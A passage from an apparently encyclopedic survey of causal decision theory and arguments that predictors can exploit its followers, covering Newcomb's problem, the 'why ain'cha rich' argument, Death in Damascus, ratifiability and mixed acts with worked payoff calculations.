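# Defenses of causal decision theory against exploitability arguments

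## What causal decision theory says and what it means to exploit an agent

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when she does not know how things will turn out. Causal decision theory (CDT) is a family of theories on which she should choose the act she can expect to have the best effects. Its main rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), recommends the act that would be the best news if she learned that she had done it. The theories usually agree, because good effects and good news usually go together, but they can disagree when someone can predict the agent. Critics of CDT use such cases to argue that a predictor or seller who knows that an agent reasons causally can take money from her with her full consent. CDT is the prevailing view among theorists who distinguish it from EDT, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*.

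### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the case that divided decision theorists, and Nozick (1969) published it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. An agent stands in front of two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor forecasts her choice better than chance and fixes the payoffs before she makes it. He has put the million in the opaque box if and only if he expected her to take that box alone. She knows all of this, and her choice cannot change what is in the boxes.

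| | He expected one box | He expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| She takes only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) gives the predictor a record of 99% correct predictions, which makes the arithmetic easy. Suppose also that the agent cares only about money and values each additional dollar equally.

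An evidentialist treats each choice as evidence about what is in the opaque box. If she takes it alone, there is a 99% chance that the million is inside, so the choice is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If she takes both boxes, there is only a 1% chance, so the choice is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. She therefore takes only the opaque box, and with these payoffs she would do so whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

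A causalist starts from the fact that the million is either in the opaque box or not. Let q be her present confidence that it is there. Taking the opaque box alone is worth q × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever q is. The predictor's record affects only q. If she is sure that she will take both boxes, she will put q at about 1%, and will expect about $11,000 from taking both and $10,000 from taking only the opaque one. She and the evidentialist therefore agree about how much money a two-boxer is likely to get, but she denies that she would have got more by leaving the $1,000 behind.

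### The two formulas

Causalists have written their rule in several ways. The version that David Lewis published in 1981 is the most convenient:

U(a) = Σₖ P(k) · u(a, k)

Here a is an act and k is a dependency hypothesis, which is a complete account of whether and how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what she does now. P(k) is her degree of belief in k, and u(a, k) is the value of what she gets if she does a and k is true. The act's causal expected utility is the average of its values under the different hypotheses, weighted by her degree of belief in each. In Newcomb's problem there are two hypotheses. If the opaque box contains the million, taking only that box brings $1,000,000 and taking both brings $1,001,000. If it is empty, taking only that box brings nothing and taking both brings $1,000.

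The evidential formula differs only in the weights:

V(a) = Σₖ P(k | a) · u(a, k)

P(k | a) is the agent's degree of belief in k, supposing that she does a. An evidentialist therefore evaluates each act using the beliefs she has about how the world already is, supposing that she does that act, while a causalist uses her current beliefs for every act.

The two formulas give the same answer when the link between act and outcome is an ordinary causal one. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She values passing without fun at 1, failing without fun at −8, passing with fun at 5 and failing with fun at −2. She gives herself a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she does not. The evidential values are 0.1 for studying and −0.6 for not studying. For the causal calculation, suppose she is 20% confident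 that she will pass either way, 70% confident that she will pass only if she studies, and 10% confident that she will fail either way. The causal value of studying is then 0.2 × 1 + 0.7 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and that of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.7 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−2) = −0.6. In Newcomb's problem, the formulas give different answers because the correlation between choice and money does not come from any effect of the choice.

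MacDermott and colleagues use causal graphs to describe the contrast. An evidentialist conditions on the act, while a causalist imagines an intervention that sets it from outside. They also describe how one might estimate the expected winnings under each approach from data. For the evidential estimate, one could observe similar agents facing the problem and average the winnings for each choice. For the causal estimate, an experimenter would have to assign the choices at random, in a way the predictor could not foresee. The two-boxers in that experiment would come out $1,000 ahead on average.

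Before Lewis, Robert Stalnaker, and after him Allan Gibbard and William Harper, had formulated causal decision theory using the probabilities of counterfactual conditionals, statements of the form "if she were to do a, then o would result". Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, points out that "if she had taken one box, she would have got the million" can sound true of a woman who took both, because a good predictor would have foreseen the different choice. Causalists want the reading that holds the prediction fixed, on which she would have got nothing. Stalnaker's version also requires a fact about what would have happened, and with a coin toss there may not be one. Gallow imagines someone deciding whether to pay $100 for a bet that pays $1 on heads. If neither "he would lose $99" nor "he would lose $100" is true, both get probability zero, so the bet gets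 value zero and the rule permits him to take it. Lewis avoided this absurd result by letting a dependency hypothesis specify the chances of outcomes instead of definite outcomes.

These differences in formulation matter little for exploitation, and all the versions favor taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. They share the idea, as Gallow puts it, that an agent should care only about things she is in a position to affect.

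### Causal dominance

The causalist's verdict in Newcomb's problem rests on causal dominance, a principle that many people find hard to give up. According to this principle, one should not choose an act if another does better in every state, where the choice cannot affect which state holds. Taking both boxes is $1,000 better whether or not the million is there, and the agent cannot affect whether it is.

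Without the principle's final clause, the student could argue that studying wastes an evening whether she is going to pass or fail, so she should go out. Her mistake is to assume that her choice doesn't affect whether she passes.

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* supports the causalist's use of dominance with a thought experiment. Suppose a friend has seen inside the opaque box and can signal to the agent which choice would bring her more. The friend will signal "both" whether the box is full or empty. The agent therefore knows the advice in advance, and it seems perverse to do the opposite merely because no such friend exists. I think this is about as good as the case for two-boxing gets, and it explains why causalists have mostly tried to answer the charge of exploitability without giving up dominance.

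### Three charges

"CDT agents do badly" can mean several things. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that authors often claim one decision theory outperforms another without defining good performance. Arguments about exploitation are vague in the same way unless they distinguish three charges.

The mildest charge against causalists is that they end up poorer than the followers of a rival theory. This happens in Newcomb's problem, where one-boxers nearly always leave with a million dollars and two-boxers nearly always leave with a thousand. Philosophers dispute whether this argument from riches shows any irrationality, since the two-boxers may have faced worse options. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), who are critics of CDT, concede that no theory could make its followers the richest in every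 problem. For any theory, someone can devise a problem that pays people for following a different one. The two-boxer also loses nothing in Newcomb's problem, because she stakes nothing and leaves with $1,000. If the predictor tried to charge admission, she would foresee an empty opaque box and refuse to pay more than $1,000.

A charge of expected loss is more serious. Here the agent loses money on average although she could have walked away at no cost. This is the sense of exploitation that matters for CDT, and the option of walking away distinguishes it from robbery or bad luck. The causalist can reply that the two sides disagree about how to compute an expectation. The purchase may look profitable given the agent's beliefs before she acts, and only someone who takes the act itself into account will see a bad deal. That reply is less comfortable if the seller repeats the offer to thousands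 of causalists and profits overall.

A sure loss is a loss in every outcome, not just on average. Hájek (2009), in *Dutch Book Arguments*, defines a Dutch book as a set of bets at prices that guarantee a net loss. Suppose a gambler is 40% confident that horse A will win and 40% confident that horse B will, but only 60% confident that one of them will. A bookmaker sells her a $1 bet on each horse for 40 cents each and buys from her a $1 bet on "A or B" for 60 cents. She has paid 80 cents and received 60, so she is down 20 cents. If either horse wins, she collects $1 and pays out $1. If neither wins, no more money changes hands. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains, every bet in such a set is fair given the agent's own degrees of confidence, and the loss comes from the combination.

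Critics have tried to construct Dutch books against CDT from offers spread over time, each of which a causal decision theorist accepts when it is made. This raises a different dispute over whether a series of choices can be irrational when each choice in it was rational. Oesterheld and Conitzer themselves advise caution about cases with several decisions, and they base their main argument on a single purchase.

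For a causalist, losing money, whether in expectation or for certain, is a more serious practical problem than missing the million in Newcomb's problem. Whoever runs Newcomb's problem only gives money away, so nobody has a commercial motive to run it. A causalist can admit that she would do poorly there and keep her theory on the ground that she will never meet the predictor. But Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that if an arrangement makes her pay, other people gain by putting her in it, so she can no longer count on its being rare. How worried she should be depends on how predictable she is. MacDermott and colleagues note that other agents can copy or inspect an AI system's source code or weights, so AI systems may meet capable predictors much more often than people do.

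Evidentialists can also make odd payments. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a case in which the predictor threatens to reveal what is in the opaque box unless the agent pays $100,000. An evidentialist pays. If she saw the contents, her choice would no longer give her any evidence about them, so she would take both boxes, and learning now that she will take both is evidence that the million isn't there. With a 99% accurate predictor, she values paying and then taking one box at $890,000, and refusing at $11,000. To a causalist, she is paying $100,000 to avoid free information. The case is a reason not to assume that every odd payment counts against CDT alone, though it is not a clear case of exploitation, since most of those who pay still leave rich.

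### Ways to defend the theory

Oesterheld and Conitzer sort the possible replies by how much they concede. A causalist may deny that anyone could set up the damaging cases, because they require a seller who can predict her. She may grant that the cases are possible but argue that the theory isn't meant for them, so losses in them don't count against it. She may accept the losses but maintain that her choices were rational. Or she may amend the theory and try to keep causal dominance. The only remaining option is to abandon dominance, and two-boxing with it.

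The amendments start from orthodox CDT, the rule of maximizing causal expected utility given the agent's current beliefs. Ratificationists add that she may choose only an act that is still best on the supposition that she has decided on it. In deliberational CDT, she treats her own inclinations as evidence about what the predictor foresaw, and she acts only once her beliefs have stopped changing. Both proposals often lead to a mixed act, in which she leaves the choice to a chance device with set probabilities, and they then depend on whether the predictor can foresee the device's outcome.

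Other defenders keep the formula and consider series of choices. On a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as common, an agent directly controls only her present choice, so a series of choices is rational if each choice in it is. That would greatly weaken an argument based on a Dutch book spread over a week. An agent who foresees a problem can also precommit, which means taking a step now that fixes a later choice or changes its payoffs. Causalists accept this. Before the predictor makes his forecast, a causalist would pay to bind herself to taking one box, because a commitment made then helps cause the million to be in it.

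Even when no contract is on offer, a causalist can distinguish acts from dispositions, which are standing tendencies to choose that a predictor may detect in advance. She can say that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box but irrational to take one box when the time comes.

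## Newcomb's problem: does ending up poorer show a choice to be irrational?

Since the 1970s, one-boxers in Newcomb's problem have taunted two-boxers with the question "If you're so smart, why aren't you rich?" This is the mildest charge against causalists, but their answer to it affects which of the more serious charges they can answer in the same way.

### The argument from riches

Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, gave the taunt the form of an argument. Its steps, as Weatherson (2024) reports them in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, are roughly these:

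1. In Newcomb problems, one-boxing brings in more on average than two-boxing.
2. Everyone can see that this is true.
3. So one-boxing foreseeably does better than two-boxing.
4. So CDT tells anyone who faces the problem to take the option that foreseeably does worse.

Ahmed and Price conclude that taking one box is rational. Causalists can accept all four steps, suitably understood, and still reject that conclusion.

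Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, warns that the argument from average returns may be circular. An option's average return is its evidential expected value, so anyone who assumes that rational agents maximize average return has already assumed EDT. He thinks the argument works better as an inference to the best explanation. Followers of EDT end up richer, and the best explanation is supposed to be that EDT's advice is better. A causalist then has to find a better explanation of the difference in wealth.

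### Better choices or better options

Gibbard and Harper offered a defense of two-boxing in 1978. They argued that one-boxers do well because the predictor gave them better options, and that an agent should be judged by what she did with the options she had. Lewis agreed in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981). He wrote that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational." He preferred to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, since the money is in place before anyone chooses. James Joyce defended a similar reply in 1999, and Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, calls it the opportunity defense.

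Wells illustrates the defense with a case he calls Bluecomb. An observer looks at each agent the day before she chooses and puts a million dollars in the opaque box if he judges that she has blue eyes. Every month Blue, who has blue eyes, takes only the opaque box, and Green, who has green eyes, takes both. Blue becomes far richer even though she leaves $1,000 behind each time, while Green could not have got more than she did. Nobody would infer from Blue's wealth that she chooses well. Wells argues that if the predictor in Newcomb's problem relies on a brain scan, whatever the scan detects has the same role as blue eyes.

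Unlike in Newcomb's problem, an evidentialist who knows the color of her own eyes takes both boxes in Bluecomb, because her choice gives her no further evidence about what is in the opaque box. Bluecomb therefore shows that a gap in wealth is poor evidence about how well people choose unless they had the same opportunities, but it doesn't show that one-boxing in Newcomb's problem is a mistake.

Lewis did not expect the defense to convert anyone. He concluded that evidentialists need not even agree that a good enough predictor can make irrational people rich. Suppose a predictor announces that he will leave a million dollars only for people he expects to make whichever choice EDT calls irrational. If that choice is taking one box, then taking one box is a sign of a million dollars, and EDT recommends it after all. The same goes for taking both. If EDT rates the two choices equally, he never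 leaves the million, so taking both is better by $1,000 and the choices aren't equal. The announcement therefore contradicts itself, and an evidentialist can never be sure when choosing, as a two-boxer can, that the predictor has reserved the riches for people who choose irrationally. Lewis called the result a standoff, and Bales (2018), in *Richness and rationality*, also argues that the argument from riches fails to resolve the debate.

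Ahmed disputes the claim that the two-boxer had no opportunity to be rich. He adapts a kind of example that Harry Frankfurt introduced into the debate about free will, in which a hidden controller stands ready to stop someone from acting otherwise. Jones must press one of two buttons, M or O, and pressing O pays $1,000. A chip in his brain watches for a neural pattern that always precedes a decision to press M but doesn't always lead to one. If the chip detects the pattern, a neurosurgeon named Black reprograms the machine so that either button pays an extra million. Pressing M is one-boxing, and pressing O is two-boxing. The chip detects nothing, and Jones presses O and gets $1,000. Ahmed argues that Jones could have got the million, because he could have pressed M and Black had made sure that he could not press M without getting it.

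The argument applies only to people who think that a controller like Black really does take away an opportunity, so Ahmed presents it as a conditional. It also requires a detector that never misses a one-boxer. When the predictor is right 99% of the time, 1% of one-boxers find an empty box, and the two-boxer can say that she would have found one too if she had left the $1,000. That reply is harder to defend with Ahmed's detector, because the outcome she claims to have avoided, pressing M and getting nothing, cannot happen.

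### Bets that evidentialists seem to lose

Causalists could break the standoff with a case in which evidentialists foreseeably end up poorer. Frank Arntzenius proposed one in 2008. The Yankees and the Red Sox play a long series of games, and the Yankees win 90% of them. Before each game the agent must bet on one of the teams. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Just before she bets, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win or lose.

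An evidentialist who hears that she will win reasons that the Red Sox bet will bring her $2 and the Yankees bet $1. If she hears that she will lose, she reasons that the Red Sox bet will cost her $1 and the Yankees bet $2. Either way she bets on the Red Sox, and she loses an average of 70 cents a game. Arntzenius's causalist treats the announcement as irrelevant to who will win, bets on the Yankees every time, and gains an average of 70 cents a game.

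Ahmed and Price object that the example is subtly incoherent and that Arntzenius averaged the returns over the wrong population of acts. In Wells's explanation of the objection, the evidentialist expects the Yankees bet to do better before the announcement, so EDT does not then tell her to bet on the Red Sox. After the announcement, she should compare herself with others who have heard it, and among them the Red Sox bettors always do a dollar better. So EDT never recommends the bet that she expects at the time to do worse.

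It is also doubtful that the causalist makes a steady 70 cents. Suppose she has just heard that she will lose. She prefers the Yankees bet only if she is more than two-thirds confident that the Yankees will win. But if she expects to bet on them and lose, she must expect them to lose. Betting on the Red Sox then looks better, and once she expects to bet that way, the Yankees look better again. Arntzenius got his result by assuming that she has no beliefs about which bet she will make.

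Wells's own example starts with an ordinary gamble. A fair coin decides whether a box contains a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice, and the agent may take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. People who take it for free gain $1,000 on average, and people who pay lose $2,000 on average. Everyone has the same chance of a check, so Wells thinks that in this case the people who pay end up poorer because they chose badly.

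He then adds a light and a predictor who forecasts whether the agent will pay for the box. The predictor turns the light on if the box contains the check and he expects her to take the box for free, and off if it contains the invoice and he expects her to pay. Otherwise, he tosses a coin to set the light. The agent can look at the light before deciding about the box, or pay $2,000 to decide without looking.

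An evidentialist who looks at the light will want to pay for the box whether the light is on or off. Suppose it is on. If she pays, the predictor almost certainly expected her to, and when he expects that, the light is on only if the check is there. If she takes the box for free, the chance of a check is only about two-thirds. With a 99% accurate predictor, she values paying at $2,900 and taking the box for free at $2,700. If the light is off, the values are −$3,700 and −$3,900. But before looking, she values paying at −$2,000 and taking the box for free at $1,000. She can foresee that she will pay if she looks, so she spends $2,000 to avoid looking and then takes the box for free, for an average loss of $1,000. A causalist looks at the light, takes the box for free whatever she sees, and gains $1,000 on average.

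Ahmed (2020), in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, denies that Wells has found a problem in which evidentialists do worse with the same opportunities. Weatherson reads Ahmed as objecting that the two agents do not start equal. The evidentialist knows that she will follow EDT when she reaches the box, and the causalist knows that she will follow CDT, so they have different evidence about what will happen if they look. Weatherson thinks this objection would also apply to Newcomb's problem, where the two-boxer expects the opaque box to be empty and the one-boxer expects it to be full. If agents' winnings cannot be compared fairly when they have different beliefs about their own choices, then the argument from riches fails in Newcomb's problem, the case it was designed for.

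That seems right as a point against evidentialists who use the argument. But causalists should be careful about relying on Wells's game. In doing so they fault an agent for paying to avoid her own later choice, and critics have constructed a case in which the causalist does the same.

### A coin, a signal and a demon

Weatherson's own example avoids Ahmed's complaint. A fair coin lands, and only the player sees the result. She announces "up" or "down," and then a demon tries to guess how the coin landed. Before the game, the demon predicts her strategy, meaning what she would announce after heads and after tails. This prediction is almost never wrong. Her announcement cannot affect the prediction, but it can affect the guess. Her payoffs, in units of value, are as follows.

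| Coin and announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, "up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, "down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, "up" | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, "down" | 0 | 44 |

After heads she says "up" whichever decision theory she follows, and the demon knows this. After tails, her expected payoff depends on what the demon predicted she would say. Suppose it expected "up" after tails as well. It then learns nothing about the coin from hearing "up," so it guesses at random, and she averages 34. If she surprises it by saying "down," it also guesses at random, and she averages 22. Now suppose it expected "down" after tails. If she says "up," it wrongly concludes that the coin landed heads, and she gets 40. If she says "down," it correctly guesses tails, and she gets 44.

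| After tails | Demon expected "up" | Demon expected "down" |
|---|---|---|
| She says "up" | 34 | 40 |
| She says "down" | 22 | 44 |

An evidentialist assumes that the demon has predicted her correctly, so she compares 34 with 44 and says "down." Her announcements therefore always reveal how the coin landed. She gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42.

Causal theories disagree here, because "up" is better on one prediction and "down" is better on the other. Weatherson uses Gallow's 2020 theory, which in a table like this one recommends the act with the larger row total. That act is "up," with 74 against 66. A follower of the theory says "up" however the coin lands, so the demon learns nothing. The four payoffs for "up" are then equally likely, and she averages (40 + 400 + 40 + 28) / 4 = 127.

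By the standard of the argument from riches, Gallow's theory does far better than EDT. Ahmed's complaint doesn't apply, because both players have the same beliefs after tails. Each thinks that she would have said "up" after heads and that the demon foresaw this. But the result doesn't favor causal theories in general. Orthodox CDT recommends "up" only if the player is more than 25% confident that the demon expected "up," and Arntzenius's version of CDT gives the same recommendation as EDT.

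Weatherson then replaces the 400 with x, where x is any positive amount. The evidentialist still averages 42, while Gallow's follower averages (108 + x) / 4, which is more than 42 only if x is above 60. If x is 50, Gallow's follower averages 39.5, and the evidentialist is richer on average. Yet neither player has a reason to choose differently, because the payoff x can arise only after heads, when both say "up," and they disagree only about what to say after tails.

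Weatherson argues that the argument from riches shows only which theory a player would have done best to adopt before the game. Neither an evidentialist nor a causalist asks that question after seeing a coin land tails, so an evidentialist cannot consistently use the answer against a causalist. She might restrict the argument to problems with a single choice, where payoffs from elsewhere in the game cannot reverse the ranking. But in those problems, the average return is just what her own formula for valuing acts calculates, so the argument is again circular in the way Wells pointed out.

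### Fair problems

Some theorists ask which way of choosing would have been best from the start. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose that an agent ask which output of her decision procedure would have the best results, including its effects on anyone who has accurately modeled that procedure. Such an agent takes one box. If she applied the same idea to her whole strategy in Weatherson's game, she would always say "up" when x is above 60 and let her announcements reveal the coin when x is below 60. She would match the richer player in both cases, and Weatherson says his example does not count against theories of this kind.

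Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people can devise problems that reward bad theories. Their example is "alphabetical decision theory," which tells the agent to pick whichever act comes first in the alphabet and would do very well with a predictor who paid only its followers. They call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how she behaves in it, whatever reasoning produced the behavior. A problem in which a predictor scanned people's brains for CDT and punished them for it would be unfair. They argue that Newcomb's predictor cares only whether people take one box or two.

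The causalist cannot complain that the predictor is biased against her theory, because he leaves the opaque box empty for anyone he expects to take both boxes, whatever their reasons. But he acts on a forecast of her behavior, which she can no longer affect by the time she chooses. She will say that Yudkowsky and Soares assume what she disputes when they count a reward for predicted behavior as a reward for behavior.

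Yudkowsky and Soares also admit that they have no precise definition of fairness. Suppose that someone keeps a copy of an agent who follows their theory and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The payoffs depend only on behavior, yet the original agent always loses, while followers of other theories may win. Yudkowsky and Soares regard the game as unfair to her, but they do not know how to turn it into an equivalent game for followers of another theory.

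### How the predictor does it

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that the problem has stayed unresolved because people have not asked how the predictor works. Someone could build a modest predictor today from statistical patterns in data such as people's ages and course grades. If it were right 60% of the time, one-boxers would average $600,000 and two-boxers $401,000, so EDT would still recommend taking one box. Neal thinks that once people picture such a predictor, they will see that they should take both boxes. This case is close to Bluecomb, although Neal stipulates that nothing the participant knows about herself should change her estimate of how likely the predictor is to be right.

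Neal argues that near-perfect prediction would require simulating the participant's thoughts. On a functionalist view of consciousness, which holds that anything running the same mental processes has the same experiences, the participant cannot then tell whether she is the real person or the simulation. If she is the simulation, her choice helps to cause the million to be in the box. Suppose that there is one simulation, that she thinks there is a 1% chance she is it, and that she cares about what the real participant wins. Taking one box then adds an expected $10,000 through the simulation's effect on the prediction, while taking both adds only $990 through the real choice. CDT therefore recommends taking one box, and a causalist who does so ends up rich.

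Neal's argument narrows the range of cases in which causalists do badly, but it depends on a disputed view of consciousness and on there being no other way to predict choices almost perfectly. It also doesn't rule out a modestly accurate predictor. With such a predictor, two-boxers still end up poorer on average and still need the opportunity defense.

### Losses that the agent could have declined

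In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow imagines a two-boxer who decides that the long-run sign of rationality is how much wealth people create, regardless of how much they end up with. This fits the opportunity defense well, since the two-boxer does $1,000 better by that measure.

A causal decision theorist can say that she ended up poorer because she had worse options than other people, but this defense helps her much less if she pays for a gamble that loses money on average. She could have refused the gamble and kept the money she started with, whatever the seller had predicted, so she cannot explain the loss by saying that he kept riches from her. Wells blames people who pay $3,000 for a free box because they had the same opportunities as everyone else and did worse with them. Likewise, everyone who can turn the seller down has the same opportunity to lose nothing.

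A causalist who buys can still reply that the gamble looked profitable before she acted. But that reply concerns which beliefs she should use to value a purchase, and it doesn't depend on a shortage of opportunities.

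## Death in Damascus: choosing only what one would still endorse once chosen

In Newcomb's problem, a causalist takes both boxes whatever she expects herself to do. In other problems, her best act depends on what she thinks the predictor foresaw, and that belief changes as she makes up her mind. The best known of these is Death in Damascus, from the 1978 paper in which Gibbard and Harper set out their version of CDT.

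### Why neither city will do

*Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt 2019) traces versions of the story to the ninth century. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death looks surprised and says he will come for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo overnight, and the next day Death knocks on his door there. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

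In Death in Damascus, Death works from an appointment book that he filled in weeks ago, using highly reliable predictions. A traveler will die tomorrow if the book names the city she is in, and otherwise she will survive. She knows all this and must choose between Damascus and Aleppo. Suppose she values survival at 10 and death at 0, and the book is right 99% of the time.

| | The book says Damascus | The book says Aleppo |
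|---|---|---|
| She stays in Damascus | 0 | 10 |
| She goes to Aleppo | 10 | 0 |

Neither act dominates the other, so CDT's recommendation depends on her beliefs about the book. Suppose she first thinks it probably names Damascus, where she lives. CDT then recommends Aleppo. But deciding on Aleppo gives her evidence that Death foresaw it, and she becomes 99% sure that he will be there. Going to Aleppo is now worth 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 and staying is worth 0.99 × 10 = 9.9, so she should stay. If she decides to stay, the values are reversed and she should go.

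An evidentialist avoids this instability. Each city is worth 0.1 to her, so a small attraction in one of them will settle her choice. In *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, Harper (1986) imagines that staying in Damascus would let her visit her mother. Gibbard and Harper had blamed the instability on the case rather than on CDT, but Plommer (2015) remarks in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions* that this is little help to someone who has to decide what to do.

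### Ratifiability

Richard Jeffrey, who had developed evidential decision theory, gave the standard diagnosis in 1983. He advised choosing on behalf of "the person you expect to be when you will have chosen" (quoted in Halpern 2018, *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts*), and he called such a choice ratifiable. According to *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (Skyrms 1990), examples like Newcomb's problem had convinced Jeffrey that his evidential formula does not always pick the right act. He hoped ratifiability would correct it without bringing in causation.

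Jeffrey's test asks the agent to suppose that she has finally decided on an act but has not yet done it. Paul Weirich in 1985 and Harper in 1986 asked her to suppose the act itself, and they used the causal formula to compare it with the alternatives. In the notation of the earlier sections, their test uses this quantity:

U(b | a) = Σₖ P(k | a) · u(b, k)

Let U(b | a) be the causal expected utility of b, calculated with the beliefs the agent has on the supposition that she does a. An act a is ratifiable if U(a | a) is at least as high as U(b | a) for every act b open to her. To apply this test, the agent updates her beliefs on the supposition that she does a, as an evidentialist would, but then uses those same beliefs to evaluate every alternative, as a causalist would.

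In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, suppose the agent takes only the opaque box. She is then 99% confident that it contains the million, so her choice is worth $990,000 and taking both would be worth $991,000. One-boxing therefore fails the test. If she takes both, taking both is still $1,000 better, so two-boxing passes. Leaving the choice to a chance device also fails, because whatever the odds, she would do better to take both boxes for certain. Two-boxing is therefore the only ratifiable option, which is the result Jeffrey wanted. He later conceded, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, that adding ratifiability to EDT does not make it agree with CDT in every case.

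Harper's rule is to exclude every unratifiable act and then choose the remaining act with the highest causal expected utility on current beliefs. This can conflict with orthodox CDT, which might favor an excluded act. Harper excludes unratifiable acts because committing to one gives the agent evidence that the commitment is irrational.

### Letting a coin decide

Harper's rule needs a ratifiable option, and in Death in Damascus he found one in a mixed act, in which the traveler tosses a fair coin to choose her city. Harper assumes that Death can foresee that she will toss a coin but not how it will land. Wherever Death waits, she then has an even chance of missing him, so the toss is worth 5. The toss is ratifiable because, if she supposes that she will toss the coin, she has no reason to expect Death in one city more than the other, so going straight to either is also worth 5. Uneven odds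 would not be ratifiable. If she gave Damascus a 60% chance, for example, she could expect Death to wait there and would prefer to go to Aleppo for certain.

The same device defends Harper's rule against an example by Brian Skyrms. An agent picks one of three shells and keeps any money under it. A very good predictor has already placed the money as follows.

| | He expected shell 1 | He expected shell 2 | He expected shell 3 |
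|---|---|---|---|
| She picks shell 1 | $0.10 | $0 | $0 |
| She picks shell 2 | $0 | $10 | $200 |
| She picks shell 3 | $0 | $100 | $20 |

Shell 1 is the only ratifiable shell, and it pays ten cents. But a device that picks shell 2 two-thirds of the time and shell 3 one-third of the time is also ratifiable. Supposing she uses it, shell 2, shell 3 and the device are each worth about $73. Harper thought the device was plainly the sensible choice.

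Halpern proved that a ratifiable option always exists under two conditions. First, in each state of the world, a mixed act must yield only its component acts' outcomes, with the set probabilities. Second, mixing must provide no evidence of its own, so that the agent's beliefs given the mixed act are the average of her beliefs given each component, weighted by those probabilities. The proof closely follows John Nash's argument that every finite game has an equilibrium if players may randomize.

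Both conditions can fail. Halpern describes a predictor who normally puts $1,000 in whichever of two boxes he expects the agent to leave, but puts it in the red box if he expects her to randomize. An agent who decides to randomize would then rather take the red box, and one who decides on the red box would rather take the blue one. Reed Richter had shown in 1984 that a charge for randomizing can also leave no ratifiable option. Harper called cases with no ratifiable act "genuinely pathological" and was content for CDT to make no recommendation in them. Halpern sees nothing pathological about a charge, since randomizing takes mental effort. Armendt has a more basic reservation, that adding a coin to a problem changes it.

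### A bet between brothers

Plommer argues that the usual calculation of a mixed act's value is wrong whenever the predictor can foresee the act that finally results. He is arguing against Frank Arntzenius and David Wallace, who had used mixed acts to answer counterexamples to CDT that Andy Egan published in 2007.

He explains the error with a bet about pets. An animal shelter will send either two cats or two dogs, depending on a coin toss, and the animals will be called Tom and Tim. A $100 bet that Tim is a cat is fair, and so is a $100 bet that he is a dog. A friend now proposes that you must bet that Tim is a dog if Tom is a cat, and that Tim is a cat if Tom is a dog. Each bet is fair on its own, but under this rule you are certain to lose, because the fact that determines which bet you make also makes that bet lose.

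A mixed act has the same fault if the predictor knows how it will turn out. In Plommer's example, a host foresees which of two boxes a contestant will open and puts $100 in the other. Opening box A also earns a $10 bonus. On the standard calculation, she should open A with probability 11/20. Each box is then worth $55, and so, supposedly, is the mixed act. But the host has foreseen which box she will end up opening, so the $100 is never in it. She can win only the bonus, which makes the mixed act worth 11/20 × $10 = $5.50. Given that she has chosen it, she would do far better to open either box outright.

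Plommer shows that this is quite general. Let M be the act of doing a with probability p and otherwise b, where neither a nor b is ratifiable, and suppose that the predictor is as good at foreseeing acts that result from M as any others. Then:

U(M | M) = p · U(a | a) + (1 − p) · U(b | b)

U(a | M) = p · U(a | a) + (1 − p) · U(a | b)

The two lines differ only in their last term. Since b is not ratifiable, a is better than b on the supposition that she does b, so the second line is larger. Given that she has chosen M, she would rather do a outright, and by the same reasoning b outright. So no mixed act can be ratifiable. This doesn't contradict Halpern's theorem, because his first condition fails here. If Death is in Aleppo and foresees the coin, the coin always sends the traveler to Aleppo, rather than half the time.

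Plommer thinks that Death in Damascus has to be read this way, because the story would lose its point if the traveler could get an even chance by tossing a coin. He concludes that rationality cannot require ratifiability, because an agent cannot be obliged to take an option she doesn't have. Harper would reply that this Death is one of his pathological cases. But then his solution depends mostly on the assumption that Death can't foresee the coin toss, and whoever designs the problem can drop that assumption.

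### A coin for sale

In Ahmed's *Dicing with Death* (2014), Death can foresee where the traveler will go if she makes up her own mind, however she does it, but he cannot foresee the toss of a particular coin. The coin's owner, a merchant, will let her use it for a small fee, f. Paying gives her an even chance of survival, whereas she will almost certainly die if she refuses.

Under CDT, she should never pay for the coin. Let r be her confidence that Death is in Aleppo. Staying in Damascus is worth 10r, going to Aleppo is worth 10(1 − r), and the coin is worth 5 − f. Either r or 1 − r is at least one half, so one of the cities is always worth at least 5, which is more than the coin is worth for any fee f > 0.

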